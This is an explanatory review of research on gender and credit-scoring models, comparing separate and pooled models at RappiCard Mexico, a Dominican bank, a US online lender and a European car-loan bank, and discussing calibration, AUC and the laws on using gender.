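Rebalancing gives women more influence over a model they share with men. A lender that is allowed to use gender can instead train one model only on women and another only on men, so that men's records have no effect on predictions for women. Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2024), in *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History*, tried this with data from a Mexican credit card company. The separate models ranked women by risk no better than a pooled model did, but the company would have approved more women by using them. It is unclear whether those extra women were good risks. An earlier project at a bank in the Dominican Republic reported higher scores for most women, but that does not show the scores were more accurate.

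### Cardholders without a credit score

RappiCard Mexico is a joint venture between Banorte, a large bank, and Rappi, a delivery app. Some of its applicants have no credit history, or too little for the credit bureau to give them a score. When the study began, RappiCard used a few simple rules to decide which of these people to approve. The researchers had a random sample of 686,277 such applicants who applied between November 2020 and November 2022. RappiCard had approved about one in five of them.

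Chioda and colleagues limited their sample to the 123,042 cardholders who had used the card and held it for at least 120 days after their first purchase. Of these, 46,928 (38 per cent) were women. The cardholders were 25 years old on average, and the researchers counted anyone who fell more than 60 days behind as a defaulter.

The inputs included each person's phone type and email provider, every item they had ordered through the app, and a score that local firms sell based on phone records. The credit bureau also supplied a substitute score, based mostly on where the applicant lived.

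Chioda and colleagues trained XGBoost models on 80 per cent of the cardholders and tested them on the rest. The pooled model used gender as an input, so it could in principle learn that another input predicted different outcomes for women and men. They expected separate models to capture such differences more fully, because each could also have its own inputs and settings.

### No better at ranking women

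| AUC for | Pooled model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.757 | 0.755 |
| Women | 0.744 | 0.740 |
| Everyone | 0.752 | 0.750 |

Separate models did not rank women or men more accurately. The differences are small enough to ignore. Removing neighbourhood data from the women's model raised its AUC by 0.003, so changes of a few thousandths can come from the training process alone.

The women-only model didn't rank women more accurately than the pooled model, which suggests that fitting mostly men did not make the pooled model less accurate for women. The women-only model was trained on about 37,500 women, so a shortage of records probably didn't limit it much. Blattner and Nelson's separate models for minority and low-income mortgage applicants didn't improve rankings either.

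The pooled model's gap of 0.013 between men and women may be due to chance. If about a fifth of the cardholders defaulted, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives a margin of error of about 0.017 for this gap.

The gap, if real, probably comes more from the inputs than from the number of women in the sample. When the researchers removed the data on phones, email and other basic user characteristics, the AUC fell by 0.046 for the men's model and 0.034 for the women's, leaving the two almost equal at 0.709 and 0.706. The removed data seem to predict men's risk slightly better than women's, and adding more women of the same kind to the sample would not change that.

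AUC was higher for both women and men with longer purchase histories. Among women, it was 0.690 for those who had placed no more than two orders through the app and 0.769 for those who had placed 27 or more. The figures for men were 0.710 and 0.773. A lack of orders can't explain women's lower overall AUC, because women had placed slightly more orders than men, an average of 24.9 compared with 23.0.

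### More women approved

RappiCard aimed for a default rate of at most about 20 per cent, so Chioda and colleagues used a predicted risk of 20 per cent as the cut-off. They then compared the decisions each approach would have produced for the people in the test set, all of whom had actually been given cards.

| Decision | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Approved under both approaches | 52.0% | 52.0% |
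| Refused under both | 40.2% | 42.6% |
| Approved only by the separate models | 5.7% | 2.6% |
| Approved only by the pooled model | 2.2% | 2.8% |

The women's model accepted 12.3 per cent of the women the pooled model refused and refused 4.0 per cent of the women the pooled model accepted. Women's overall approval rate therefore rose from 54.2 to 57.7 per cent, while men's barely changed, from 54.8 to 54.6 per cent.

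The pooled model had already approved women and men at nearly the same rate, so the separate models mainly opened a small gap in women's favour. Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2024) argue in *Equitable AI Challenge*, a summary for the US aid agency that helped to fund the work, that the way lenders build credit models is a major reason for women's lower access to credit. At RappiCard, however, pooling women and men explains very little of any such gap, at least among people who had passed the company's first rules.

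A separate model for women can change who is approved without changing the AUC. Suppose two women would both repay, and the pooled model puts their risks at 15 and 22 per cent. If the women's model swaps the two figures and the lender's cutoff lies between them, the first woman loses her card and the second gains one. The AUC stays the same because the repayers as a group have the same set of predicted risks as before. In a test set of 9,400 women, many changes that do affect the AUC can also cancel out.

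Random reshuffling of this kind may explain all the changes among men, since about as many gained as lost. It doesn't explain why 2.6 times as many women gained as lost. The women's model must have predicted lower risks than the pooled model for many of the women near the cut-off. The pooled model may have overestimated those women's risk, in which case the new decisions were better, or the women's model may have underestimated it.

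A third possibility is that the women's model distinguished less sharply between women. A model trained on fewer records often makes predictions closer to the average. If the average risk among women is below the 20 per cent cut-off, pulling every prediction towards that average moves some women from above the cut-off to below it and none the other way.

Slides by Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2025), which have the same title as the 2024 paper, offer some evidence that the models used different information about women and men. Among people with the fewest orders, purchase data made up 48 per cent of the 25 most important inputs for women and 28 per cent for men. But a model can rely on an input without predicting better as a result, and removing all the purchase data reduced accuracy slightly less in the women's model (by 0.024) than in the men's (by 0.027).

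### Did the newly approved women repay?

Chioda and colleagues describe the women whom only the separate model approved as low-risk, but that is the separate model's own prediction. Counting how many of these women defaulted would test it directly. They all had cards, so RappiCard knew which ones had defaulted. The test set included about 535 of them, enough to estimate their default rate to within 3.5 percentage points. If, for example, the pooled model put their average risk at 24 per cent and the separate model put it at 16 per cent, the count would show which was closer.

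The paper reports a single default rate for each approach, covering all the women and men it approved. The rate was 9.8 per cent with the pooled model and 10.2 per cent with separate models, which the researchers consider no meaningful difference. But a small change in the average can hide a large one among the few people whose approval decisions changed.

We estimate from the published percentages that the pooled model approved about 13,430 people in the test set, of whom about 1,316 defaulted. The separate models approved about 13,730, of whom about 1,400 defaulted. Using separate models would therefore have given the lender about 300 more customers and 84 more defaults, a rate of 28 per cent, which is above its limit of 20 per cent.

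That figure is a net result, because the separate models added about 930 people and dropped about 630. Either of two possible splits would be a bad sign for the separate models. If the people added and the people dropped defaulted at the same rate, that rate was 28 per cent, and those added were too risky for the lender's own cut-off. If those added defaulted at 19 per cent, just within the cut-off, those dropped must have defaulted at only about 15 per cent, so the lender would have replaced safer customers with riskier ones.

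Chance alone could move the 28 per cent estimate by about ten points in either direction, and rounding in the published figures adds several more. The estimate also combines the sexes, so the newly approved women could have repaid well while the newly approved men did not. It casts doubt on the claim that the extra women were low-risk but does not refute it.

A fairer comparison would also have had the same number of women approved under both approaches. Any lender that accepts more people from just above its old cut-off should expect its average default rate to rise. RappiCard could have approved 3.5 per cent more of the women by keeping the pooled model and slightly raising the cut-off for women. The pooled model ranked women at least as well as the separate model did, so this might have worked as well as training a new one.

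Another of the paper's measures, F1, combines recall (the share of the relevant cases that a model finds) with precision (the share of its finds that are correct). It fell from 0.743 to 0.702 for women and hardly changed for men, which could be a sign of worse decisions about women. However, the paper also reports a recall of 0.46 for women, and with that recall F1 can't exceed 0.63 under these definitions. The researchers must have calculated at least one of the two differently, so it is hard to say what the fall means.

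Selective labels limit all these results, because RappiCard had refused four-fifths of the original applicants and nobody knows how they would have repaid. Chioda and colleagues note that the company's rules may have reduced the differences between the women and men who remained, so separate models might matter more for the full range of applicants. RappiCard planned to adopt the new models and later give cards to a random sample of the people the models rejected, which would show how rejected applicants repay.

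### Later versions of the study

The 2025 slides moved the gender comparison to an appendix, which repeated the 2024 results for women and men. Their main model covered about 155,000 cards, counted defaults in the first 12 months and had an AUC of 0.796. The slides don't show how separate models for women and men would perform on this newer data.

The abstract of the version forthcoming in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, by Blumenstock, Chioda and colleagues (2026), no longer mentions gender. It instead reports that lending with a model that predicts profits earns about as much as lending with one that predicts default. *Gender-Differentiated Digital Credit Algorithms Using Machine Learning*, on Paul Gertler's website, still gives the earlier finding that separate models can make lending fairer without a substantive loss of accuracy.

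### Higher scores for Dominican women

Three of the same researchers had earlier begun a project with Asociación La Nacional de Ahorros y Préstamos (ALNAP), a bank in the Dominican Republic. MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* reported the first results in November 2019. The data covered 20,000 low-income people, half of them women. The researchers trained one model on everyone, with gender as an input, and another only on the women. According to the article, 93 per cent of women "got more credit" from the women-only model. *MIT Technology Review on IPA Study on Gender-Specific Credit Scoring* (2019), from Innovations for Poverty Action, which runs the project's fieldwork, describes the same result more modestly, as higher credit scores.

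A few months later, Sean Higgins, one of the researchers, gave a lower figure in the Financial Alliance for Women's *Gender-Differentiated Credit Scoring*. He said that about 80 per cent of women scored higher with separate models than with an equally sophisticated pooled model that included gender. He called the result preliminary because the team had not yet added phone records, such as when customers made calls and topped up their balances.

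A higher score means only that a model predicts a lower risk. Suppose a pooled model gives 1,000 women a 10 per cent risk of default and a women-only model gives them 7 per cent. If 70 of them default, the new model is right and the old one overstated their risk. If 100 default, the old model was right, and the new one would lead the bank to lend to some women who can't repay. Every woman's score rises in both cases, so the rise doesn't show which model is more accurate. A bank could also raise the scores of all its female customers without a new model, by adding ten points to each.

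The size of the Dominican result also needs explaining. Suppose the women-only model lowered the predicted risk of 93 in every 100 women by one percentage point. To keep the women's average unchanged, it would have to raise the predicted risk of the other seven by about 13 points each. If the increases didn't offset the reductions, the model predicted a lower average risk for women than the pooled model did, and only repayment data can show which average was correct.

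Higgins's explanation is that women repay more often than men, so a model that averages the two underestimates how often women repay. This explanation fits a gender-blind model, but this pooled model had gender as an input. Higgins compares the problem to predicting deaths. Young men die much more often than young women, and a model that subtracts the same amount for women at every age will miss this. As at the invented lender, correcting that mistake would normally raise some women's scores and lower others', rather than raise nearly all of them. The two models' scores might also be on different scales, which would make a simple comparison meaningless.

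Whatever the cause, it wasn't a shortage of women in the data, since they made up half of it.

Separate models require the lender to classify every customer as a woman or a man. Andrew Selbst, a law professor quoted by MIT Technology Review, worried that this could harm non-binary and transgender people. He also thought that repealing the US ban on using gender in credit decisions would make deliberate discrimination harder to police.

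### A trial that could test the scores

The Dominican researchers designed a randomised trial that could provide some of the missing evidence. J-PAL's *The Impact of a Women-Specific Credit Scoring Model* describes a sample of 1,928 women who applied for a digital loan, and 19,000 customers who allowed the researchers to use their phone records. The researchers planned to score each applicant with both a standard model and one trained only on women. An applicant would get a loan if both models approved her and be refused if neither did. If only one model approved her, she would be randomly assigned to get a loan or be refused.

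Repayment by the women who received loans after such a disagreement would show which model was right about them. If those approved only by the women-only model repaid more often than those approved only by the standard model, the women-only model would be choosing better borrowers. This comparison would also avoid much of the selective labels problem, because some women refused by the standard model would receive loans. It would still be unknown whether women refused by both models would have repaid.

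The researchers also wanted to know whether the loans helped the women, so they planned to measure outcomes six months after each application, including work, control over assets, violence by partners and ability to cope with financial shocks. Even a model that predicts repayment accurately could direct loans to women who wouldn't benefit from them.

The trial may be too small to answer these questions precisely. If the two models disagreed about 7.9 per cent of the women, as RappiCard's did, only about 150 of the 1,928 applicants would enter the random draw. With half of them receiving loans, the estimated default rate would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and the margin would be wider once the researchers split the borrowers by which model had approved them. The large share of women with higher scores suggests that the Dominican models may have disagreed more often.

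J-PAL still lists the study as ongoing, with results forthcoming. Innovations for Poverty Action gives the project's dates as 2018 to 2021.

### Mexico's lower reserves for loans to women

Mexican law allows lenders to use gender in credit scoring, and since 2021 it has required banks to take gender into account when they set aside money for possible losses. The banking regulator's *Resolución que modifica las disposiciones de carácter general* (2021) lowers the risk figures that banks must use for loans to women. Its stated aims are to recognise that these loans carry less risk and to encourage banks to lend to women at lower interest rates. It covers mortgages and non-revolving consumer loans, but not credit cards like RappiCard's.

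According to Chioda and colleagues, the rule reduces a woman's estimated probability of default by 4 per cent for personal, car and durable goods loans, 2 per cent for payroll loans and 3 per cent for most mortgages. These reductions are proportions of the original risk, not percentage points. Suppose a man and a woman each take out a personal loan of 1,000 dollars with a 10 per cent risk of default, and the bank expects to lose 60 per cent of the money if either defaults. The bank must set aside 60 dollars for the man's loan but only 57.60 dollars for the woman's, because the rule lowers her estimated risk to 9.6 per cent. The resolution also lowers the assumed severity of losses, which would reduce the reserve for her loan further.

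The rule applies the same proportional reduction to every woman with a given type of loan, so it leaves their ranking unchanged and can't correct an input that means different things for women and men. It doesn't require separate models or make a bank's predictions more accurate. The regulator relied on international evidence that women default less often, but that wasn't true of the Asian card issuer's customers. Where women default as often as men with the same estimated risk, the rule makes a bank's reserves slightly too low.

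## A US online lender and US credit scores that overestimate women's risk

Two US studies, one of an online lender and one of credit scores, compared predictions with repayment, and both found signs that women were safer borrowers than predicted. Mexico's regulator lowered the estimated risk of loans to women because of evidence that women default less often, but a lower default rate alone doesn't show that lenders overestimate women's risk, because their models may already predict it. The US online lender had almost as many female borrowers as male ones, so a shortage of women in the data is unlikely to be the main reason for its error.

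### An audit with all of the lender's inputs

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, released in December 2025 and revised in June 2026, Madison Coots, Robert Bartlett, Julian Nyarko and Sharad Goel audited a large US platform for unsecured personal loans. Software makes all the platform's approval and pricing decisions. The main data cover 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, with each borrower's monthly repayments and every input the lender used to estimate risk.

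Outside researchers rarely have all the data a lender uses. They might find that women pay more than men with the same income and debts, but not know whether the lender treated women worse or had other information about these borrowers.

US law prevents the lender from asking these customers their gender, so it estimated gender from first names. If 70 per cent of people with a certain name are women, a borrower with that name counts as 0.7 of a woman and 0.3 of a man. The results were similar when Coots and colleagues assigned each borrower the more likely gender instead. Wrong guesses would normally make differences between the sexes look smaller than they are. If 5 per cent of the people in each group belonged in the other, a true gap of one percentage point would appear as 0.9 points.

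| | Women | Men | Gender unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 31,383 | 34,375 | 13,493 |
| Share of all loans | 39.6% | 43.4% | 17.0% |
| Average loan | 9,418 dollars | 9,077 dollars | 10,165 dollars |
| Average annual rate | 19.6% | 19.7% | 19.7% |
| Defaulted | 10.5% | 11.8% | 12.3% |

The difference in default rates between women and men is too large to be due to chance, yet the two groups paid almost the same interest rates.

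### Comparing profits instead of default rates

A difference in default rates is not enough to show that a lender treats women and men differently. Approved women and men can default at different rates even if the lender predicts every risk correctly, just as they can differ in the repayment rates that Kelley and colleagues compared.

Coots and colleagues therefore compared profits, a test that goes back to the economist Gary Becker. A lender that estimates risk correctly charges riskier borrowers enough extra interest to cover their extra defaults, so it should earn about the same return from every group.

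Suppose a lender gives 100 men 1,000 dollars each for a year at 20 per cent interest, and ten of them default and repay nothing. It gets back 90 × 1,200, or 108,000 dollars, a return of 8 per cent. If only five of 100 women default, the lender can charge them 13.7 per cent and still earn 8 per cent. But if it mistakenly thinks the women are as risky as the men and charges them 20 per cent too, it gets back 114,000 dollars and earns 14 per cent, so the mistake shows up as a higher profit on women's loans.

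Real borrowers repay monthly, so the researchers used the internal rate of return. This is the rate *r* at which the repayments, discounted for the time the lender waits for them, are worth exactly what it lent:

amount lent = sum over all months *t* of (repayments in month *t*) / (1 + *r*)<sup>t</sup>

Here *r* is a monthly rate, which they converted to an annual one. They added up each group's payments month by month and calculated the return as if the group were a single borrower.

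Loans to women returned 9.1 per cent a year and loans to men 8.3 per cent. Women's loans were also more profitable than men's within each racial group. The gap is modest for any one borrower, since an interest rate 0.8 percentage points lower would have saved a woman with an average loan about 140 dollars over three years.

The test covers only the prices of loans that the lender made. If a lender refused half its female applicants at random and priced the other women's loans correctly, its profits on women and men would be equal. The researchers acknowledge this and make no claim about whether the lender's approval decisions were fair.

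### Risk aversion and shopping around

Many lenders want a higher return from riskier borrowers to compensate for the uncertainty. This lender does so openly. It estimates what share of each loan it will lose and sets a target return that rises with that share. The calculation takes account of when a borrower is likely to default:

expected loss = sum over all months of [chance of default that month × (balance owed − amount recovered)] / amount lent

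Suppose someone borrows $9,000 and has a 10 per cent chance of defaulting in the month when they still owe $6,000, and no chance of defaulting in any other month. If the lender would recover $600 after a default, it would lose $5,400, so its expected loss is 0.10 × 5,400 / 9,000, or 6 per cent of the amount borrowed.

The lender's average target return was higher for men, and it lost a larger share of the money it lent to them, so it was not deliberately earning more from women to compensate for higher risk. Under its own policy, men's loans should have been slightly more profitable than women's. The gap of 0.8 points therefore understates how far its pricing was from its targets.

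Men might also have shopped around more, accepting this lender's offers only when they were unusually good. To test this, Coots and colleagues used a second dataset of 125,345 people who applied for three-year loans between 2021 and 2023. They estimated that if everyone the lender approved had accepted the loan they first asked for, men's loans would still have been less profitable than women's.

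This simulation is less certain than the main result. Only 15.4 per cent of approved women and 13.8 per cent of approved men accepted an offer, so most of the simulated loans were never made. The researchers predicted the returns on these loans from the borrower's estimated risk, the size of the loan and the interest rate, using a formula fitted to the 2019 loans. People who turn down an offer may differ from those who accept in ways that the formula does not account for.

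A lender could also estimate women's risk correctly and charge them more because they are willing to pay more. The profit test can't distinguish this from an error in predicted risk. The researchers argue that US courts would not accept willingness to pay as a justification for higher prices, but they still needed a risk model to find out whether the predictions were wrong.

### Rebuilding the risk model

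The lender withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained an XGBoost model on the same inputs, without race or gender. They divided the loans into five parts and predicted defaults in each part with a model trained on the other four.

The rebuilt model was well calibrated for men but slightly overestimated women's risk. It made a larger error for Black borrowers, whose risk it underestimated.

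The lender's real score might not have had the same errors as the rebuilt model. To check, the researchers compared women and men who paid the same interest rate, assuming that the rate rises with the lender's estimate of risk. At any given rate, women defaulted slightly less often than men. The same pattern could appear if the lender charged women more because they were willing to pay more, but that would not explain why the rebuilt model, which sets no prices, overestimated women's risk. An error in predicted risk is therefore the most likely explanation for the two results together. Regulators could repeat the interest rate comparison elsewhere without a lender's full list of inputs, because data on rates and defaults are much easier to obtain.

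The researchers then trained a second model that also used each borrower's estimated race and gender. Its predictions matched the actual default rates of women, men and every racial group. If the lender had used it, women's approval rate would have risen by about 1.5 percentage points and men's would have fallen by about 0.5. Women's average interest rate would have stayed about the same, and men's would have risen by 0.3 points. Black applicants' approval rate would have fallen by about three points, and Black borrowers would have paid 0.8 points more in interest. These figures are only illustrative, since US law forbids lenders to use race or gender in this way.

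Some women might have paid less even though the average rate was unchanged. The additional women approved would probably have been close to the lender's limit and paid high rates, which could have offset reductions for the women it already approved. The researchers added gender and race at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of each change came from gender.

The second model corrected the calibration, but its AUC was 0.667, compared with 0.665 for the gender-blind model, each with a margin of error of about 0.004. AUC changed so little because it depends on how a model ranks borrowers, not on the level of their predicted risks. Slightly lowering every woman's predicted risk changes only the comparisons between a woman and a man whose predicted risks were already close. A lender that checked only its overall AUC would have had little reason to look for this error.

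The audit by Coots and colleagues is evidence that the model's risk estimates for women were too high on average. It doesn't show whether the model ranked women by risk less accurately than men, because it gives no separate AUCs for the two groups.

### An error with nearly equal numbers

Women were 48 per cent of the borrowers whose gender the lender could estimate. In the later data, they were 51 per cent of the applicants whose gender could be estimated. The sample included more than 31,000 women, so a lack of women's records is also unlikely to have limited the rebuilt model much.

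The researchers do not attribute the error to women's share of the data, and say the cause is hard to identify. They suggest the inputs may omit something relevant to default that differs between groups, such as whether borrowers have relatives or friends who can help with money in a bad month.

Suppose 10 per cent of women and 12 per cent of men default among borrowers with the same inputs. A gender-blind model trained on a sample that is 48 per cent women predicts about 11.0 per cent for everyone, which is one percentage point too high for the women. Giving women and men equal weight would barely change the prediction. If women were 14 per cent of the sample, as at the Asian card issuer, the model would predict 11.7 per cent, and the error for women would be 1.7 percentage points. A mostly male sample would therefore make this kind of error worse for women, but the error can occur without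 one.

The example doesn't fit the audit perfectly. With nearly equal numbers of women and men, the model should underestimate men's risk by about as much as it overestimates women's, yet the rebuilt model looked accurate for men. A model fitted to all the loans should also be about right on average, so an overestimate for women has to be offset by an underestimate for other borrowers. Part of that offset may come from the 17 per cent of borrowers whose gender was unknown, who defaulted more often than either women or men. If the model overestimated women's risk by half a point and was exactly right for men, it would have to underestimate this group's risk by about 1.2 points. The model may also have underestimated men's risk by too little to notice.

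Less is known about the lender's real model. It must have learned from earlier customers, and if most of them were men, that imbalance could have contributed to its errors in 2019.

The data have the selective labels problem, and borrowers were due to repay their 2019 loans during the pandemic, which may have affected women's and men's finances differently. The researchers expect similar errors at other lenders, but they caution that their size and direction could vary between groups of customers and types of credit.

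### Credit scores among subprime borrowers

Many US lenders also use general credit scores, which companies such as FICO calculate from people's borrowing records. *New research reveals widespread bias, inefficiency in credit scoring and mortgage lending* (Bennett, 2025) describes a study of these scores by Zilong Liu and Hongyan Liang of the University of Illinois. They looked at subprime borrowing, which is credit for people mainstream lenders consider high-risk.

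Women's scores were about 6 to 8 points lower than those of men with similar payment histories, debts and lengths of credit history. Liu and Liang found that women generally defaulted no more often than men with the same score. The scores also ranked men by risk slightly more accurately than they ranked women for most types of credit in the study, which included instalment loans and lines of credit.

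Liu argues that even a few points can lead to higher interest rates, lower credit limits and more refusals. Whether they do depends on the borrower's score. If a lender's minimum were 620, losing seven points would put a woman with a score of 622 below it, but might not affect a woman with a score of 650.

Of the three findings, the one about default is the most important for judging whether scores overestimate women's risk. If women with a score of 600 default less often than men with the same score, a lender that treats them alike overestimates the women's risk or underestimates the men's. Because the finding is that women default "equally often or less often", the scores may have been calibrated correctly for some types of credit.

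The difference in ranking is harder to interpret. Bennett gives neither the AUCs nor the number of women, so it is unclear whether the difference could be due to chance, or whether women were a small share of the sample. Even women's share of the borrowers in this study wouldn't show whether the score was trained mostly on men, because a company trained it on a much larger sample. A score can also rank a group less accurately because of what is in the group's credit files, as Blattner and Nelson found for minority and low-income applicants.

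### What the controls may leave out

The gap of 6 to 8 points is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula for US credit scores doesn't include gender. A woman and a man with identical credit records therefore get the same score. If women score lower than men with similar records, the records must differ in some way that the researchers' comparison didn't fully capture.

Credit limits show how this could happen. Suppose a woman and a man each owe $2,000 on their cards and have never paid late, but her total limit is $4,000 and his is $8,000. She is using half her limit and he is using a quarter. Scores usually fall as people use more of their limits, so hers is lower. Researchers who accounted for the amount owed but not the limit would conclude that she had lost points for being a woman.

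A gap can remain or disappear depending on which differences researchers take into account. The Federal Reserve's *Gender-Related Differences in Credit Use and Credit Scores* (2018) compared the scores of 3,931 single women and 3,776 single men aged 21 to 40. The scores ran from 501 to 990.

| Taken into account | Women's average score compared with men's |
|---|---|
| Year only | 17.7 points lower |
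| Year, age, education, race and income | 10.8 points lower |
| Year and credit history | 0.1 points lower |

The gap disappeared once the comparison included credit-record details such as debts, late payments and bankruptcies. The single women used more of their card limits than the single men did, and more of them had fallen behind on a payment at some point. Women's files were no thinner than men's, and women aged 31 to 40 had more accounts (a median of 18, compared with 14 for men) and slightly longer credit histories.

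The two results don't contradict each other, because Liu and Liang also took credit history into account and studied a different group of borrowers. But a gap of zero would not have shown that the scores were fair to women. If researchers account for everything in a score's formula, the gap has to disappear, even if the formula counts something as a sign of risk that means little for women. In the example of the two cardholders, the woman's lower score is a mistake only if she is less likely to default than a man with the same score, and researchers need repayment data to know whether she is.

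### Could the subprime sample produce the result?

Comparing women and men with the same score avoids the problem with controls, but the result may depend on who takes out subprime loans. Suppose that half the women and half the men with a score of 580 have secure jobs and a 10 per cent risk of default, while the rest have insecure jobs and a 30 per cent risk. The average risk is 20 per cent for both sexes, so the score is equally accurate for both. Now suppose that men with secure jobs can borrow from an employer or a relative, so the only men who take out subprime loans are those with insecure jobs, while both groups of women take them out. Among subprime borrowers, 20 per cent of the women and 30 per cent of the men would default. The score would seem to overestimate women's risk relative to men's, although it doesn't do so in the population as a whole.

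Such a result should still matter to a subprime lender, because among its customers, women would be safer borrowers than men with the same score. But it wouldn't show that credit scores overestimate women's risk in general.

The study's findings are nevertheless consistent with those of the audit of the online lender, which used a different source of data and didn't focus on subprime borrowers. Some research on mortgages has found similar results. FIU Business' *Is There Gender Bias in Subprime Mortgages* describes a study by Lu Fang, who found that women borrowing alone paid 0.13 percentage points more interest on subprime mortgages than women and men borrowing together, or $260 a year on a debt of $200,000. Differences in the probability of default or early repayment did not explain the gap. The Federal Reserve's 2018 study also cites research from the Urban Institute, a think tank, that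 found women paid higher mortgage rates than men relative to their risk. These findings concern interest rates, so they can't show whether a score or something else in the lending process was responsible.

### Scores in the wider population

Across the US population, women and men have almost the same average credit score. In the second quarter of 2019, men averaged 705 and women 704, according to Experian's *Women and Credit 2020* (2020). An earlier Experian analysis, reported in Rivera's *Men vs. Women* (2016), found that women averaged 675 and men 670. FICO's *IWD 2022* (2022) also reports that the averages are about the same, but it gives no figures, and FICO has an interest in presenting its scores as fair.

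These averages make it unlikely that US credit scores put women in general at a large disadvantage compared with men, but they don't show that the scores are calibrated. The online lender charged women and men almost the same average interest rate, but fewer of the women defaulted, so it overestimated their risk. Credit scores with equal averages would also overestimate women's risk if women in the wider population were safer borrowers than men.

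The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) comes closer to a test. Its researchers linked a nationally representative sample of 301,536 credit records to demographic data, mostly from the Social Security Administration. They compared each person's scores from June 2003 with how well the person had repaid by December 2004. In every major demographic group, people with higher scores had fewer serious late payments.

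The report's summary lists Asian, married and foreign-born people among those who repaid better than others with similar scores, and Black and single people among those who repaid worse. It lists neither women nor men, so if scores overestimated women's risk at the time, the error was probably small compared with the errors for the listed groups. The data are more than 20 years old, however, and both the scores and the borrowers have changed since.

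The finding about marriage suggests another possible explanation for Liu and Liang's result. If a larger share of the women than of the men in their sample were married, women would tend to default less often than men with the same score, even if gender itself made no difference.

The Federal Reserve's 2007 report also concluded that the inputs to credit scores do not act as proxies for sex. The scores therefore don't penalise women through inputs that merely reveal their sex, but without proxies, a gender-blind model can't adjust for women being safer borrowers than men with otherwise similar records.

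A score that overestimates a group's risk may still look favourable to that group by another standard. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025) tested credit scores for bias by race and class, and got opposite answers from different definitions of bias. The same could happen with gender. At the Asian microloan platform, for example, women's lower false refusal rate didn't rule out an overestimate of their risk.

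## European car loans and the laws that keep gender out of credit models

Laws in the European Union and the United States stop lenders from using a customer's gender to decide on a loan. At one European bank, leaving gender out of a car-loan model made no difference to its overall accuracy but lowered the share of unmarried women it would accept. The model ranked women by risk much less accurately than men, whether or not it used gender. A lender can still be liable under EU law if a model that ignores gender puts women at an unjustified disadvantage. The main US credit regulator stopped recognising that kind of claim in 2026.

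### 79,386 car loans

Andreeva and Matuszyk outlined their car-loan project in a 2018 conference abstract and published the full results in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?* (2019). A large bank in an EU country made the loans between 2003 and 2009, and 26.7 per cent went to women. The bank counted customers as defaulters if they missed two monthly payments in a row. By that standard, 1.30 per cent of the women and 1.82 per cent of the men defaulted.

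In the full study, Andreeva and Matuszyk compared four logistic regressions: a pooled model with gender, a pooled model without it, a model for men only and a model for women only. Besides gender, the inputs included marital status, income, time in employment, and the car's age and price. They trained the models on 80 per cent of the loans and tested them on the rest. The full study doesn't report on rebalancing.

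| AUC in the test sample | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model with gender | 0.797 | 0.915 | 0.890 |
| Pooled model without gender | 0.794 | 0.914 | 0.890 |
| Separate models | 0.806 | 0.915 | 0.894 |

Gender was a statistically significant input. In the model that included it, a woman's odds of default (her chance of defaulting divided by her chance of repaying) were 37 per cent lower than those of a man whose other inputs were the same. But removing gender hardly changed the AUC.

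The gap of 0.12 between women and men is far larger than the gaps at the Asian card issuer and RappiCard. Only 55 women in the test sample defaulted, so the gap has a margin of error of about 0.08 by the Hanley-McNeil formula. Chance is unlikely to explain all of the gap, but the true gap may be smaller. It was 0.06 in the training sample, where 220 women defaulted.

Women's small share of the sample doesn't seem to be the main reason for their lower AUC. The women-only model was fitted only to women's records, yet it raised women's AUC by just 0.012, about a tenth of the gap. For all customers together, the improvement from separate models was not statistically significant in the test sample. The comparison is not a complete test, because Andreeva and Matuszyk had chosen the inputs by how well they predicted default among women and men together, and a different set might have worked better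 for women. A shortage of women's records could also still matter, because the women-only model had more than 30 weights, estimated from records that included only 220 defaulters.

Another likely reason is that most of the inputs were less informative about women. Compared with being married, being single multiplied the odds of default by 5.4 for men and 2.3 for women, and being divorced multiplied them by 10.6 for men and 2.9 for women. Family size was an exception, as having three or more children, compared with none, tripled a woman's odds but made no clear difference to a man's.

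The pooled model without gender multiplied the odds by 4.3 for anyone who was single. That is closer to the men's figure than to the women's, as we would expect when most of the records are men's, and it exaggerates the difference in risk between single and married women. A sample with equal numbers of men and women would have produced a figure closer to the women's. Adding gender as an input wasn't enough to correct this, as at the invented lender, and the multiplier for being single was still 4.4.

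### Which applicants lose out

Andreeva and Matuszyk then simulated the bank's decisions. Reviewers had pointed out that in married couples the husband usually applies, so the researchers looked only at unmarried customers, about a fifth of the total. In one scenario, the bank refuses the 60 per cent of these customers with the highest predicted risk.

| Share accepted | Unmarried women | Unmarried men |
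|---|---|---|
| Model with gender | 55% | 29% |
| Model without gender | 46% | 35% |

The model without gender rejected about one in six of the women whom the model with gender accepted. The bank would hardly notice, since it would make the same number of loans and both models rank customers about equally well overall. Some of the rejected women may be in difficult circumstances, since the bank's female borrowers were more likely than its male borrowers to be widowed or divorced and tended to have lower incomes.

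The study doesn't show that the model with gender made better decisions, because it gives no default rates for the people whom only one model accepted. A single weight for gender lowers predicted risk by the same proportion for unmarried women as for married women, and only unmarried women's repayment records could show whether that reduction was justified. The scenario is also artificial, because the bank had approved everyone in the data.

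### How other inputs stand in for gender

Even without gender, the model accepted more of the unmarried women than of the unmarried men. When a model leaves out something that affects the outcome, the inputs connected with it absorb part of its effect, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias. In a linear model, the weight on an input changes like this:

weight without gender = weight with gender + (effect of being a woman × *d*)

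Here *d* is the difference in women's share between customers who have a characteristic and otherwise similar customers who don't. The formula is only approximate for logistic regression.

At the bank, working in a mostly female occupation rather than a mixed one had a weight of −0.51 in the model with gender and −0.61 in the model without it. Being a woman had a weight of −0.46. The formula reproduces the change if women's share is about 22 percentage points higher in mostly female occupations than in mixed ones, because −0.51 + (−0.46 × 0.22) is about −0.61. Leaving out gender also reduced the extra risk that the model assigned to widowed customers, from a weight of 1.17 to 1.02.

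Proxies like these restore some of the benefit of being a safer borrower, but often to the wrong people. If nursing counts as a female occupation, a male nurse gains from the larger weight, while a woman who drives a lorry doesn't.

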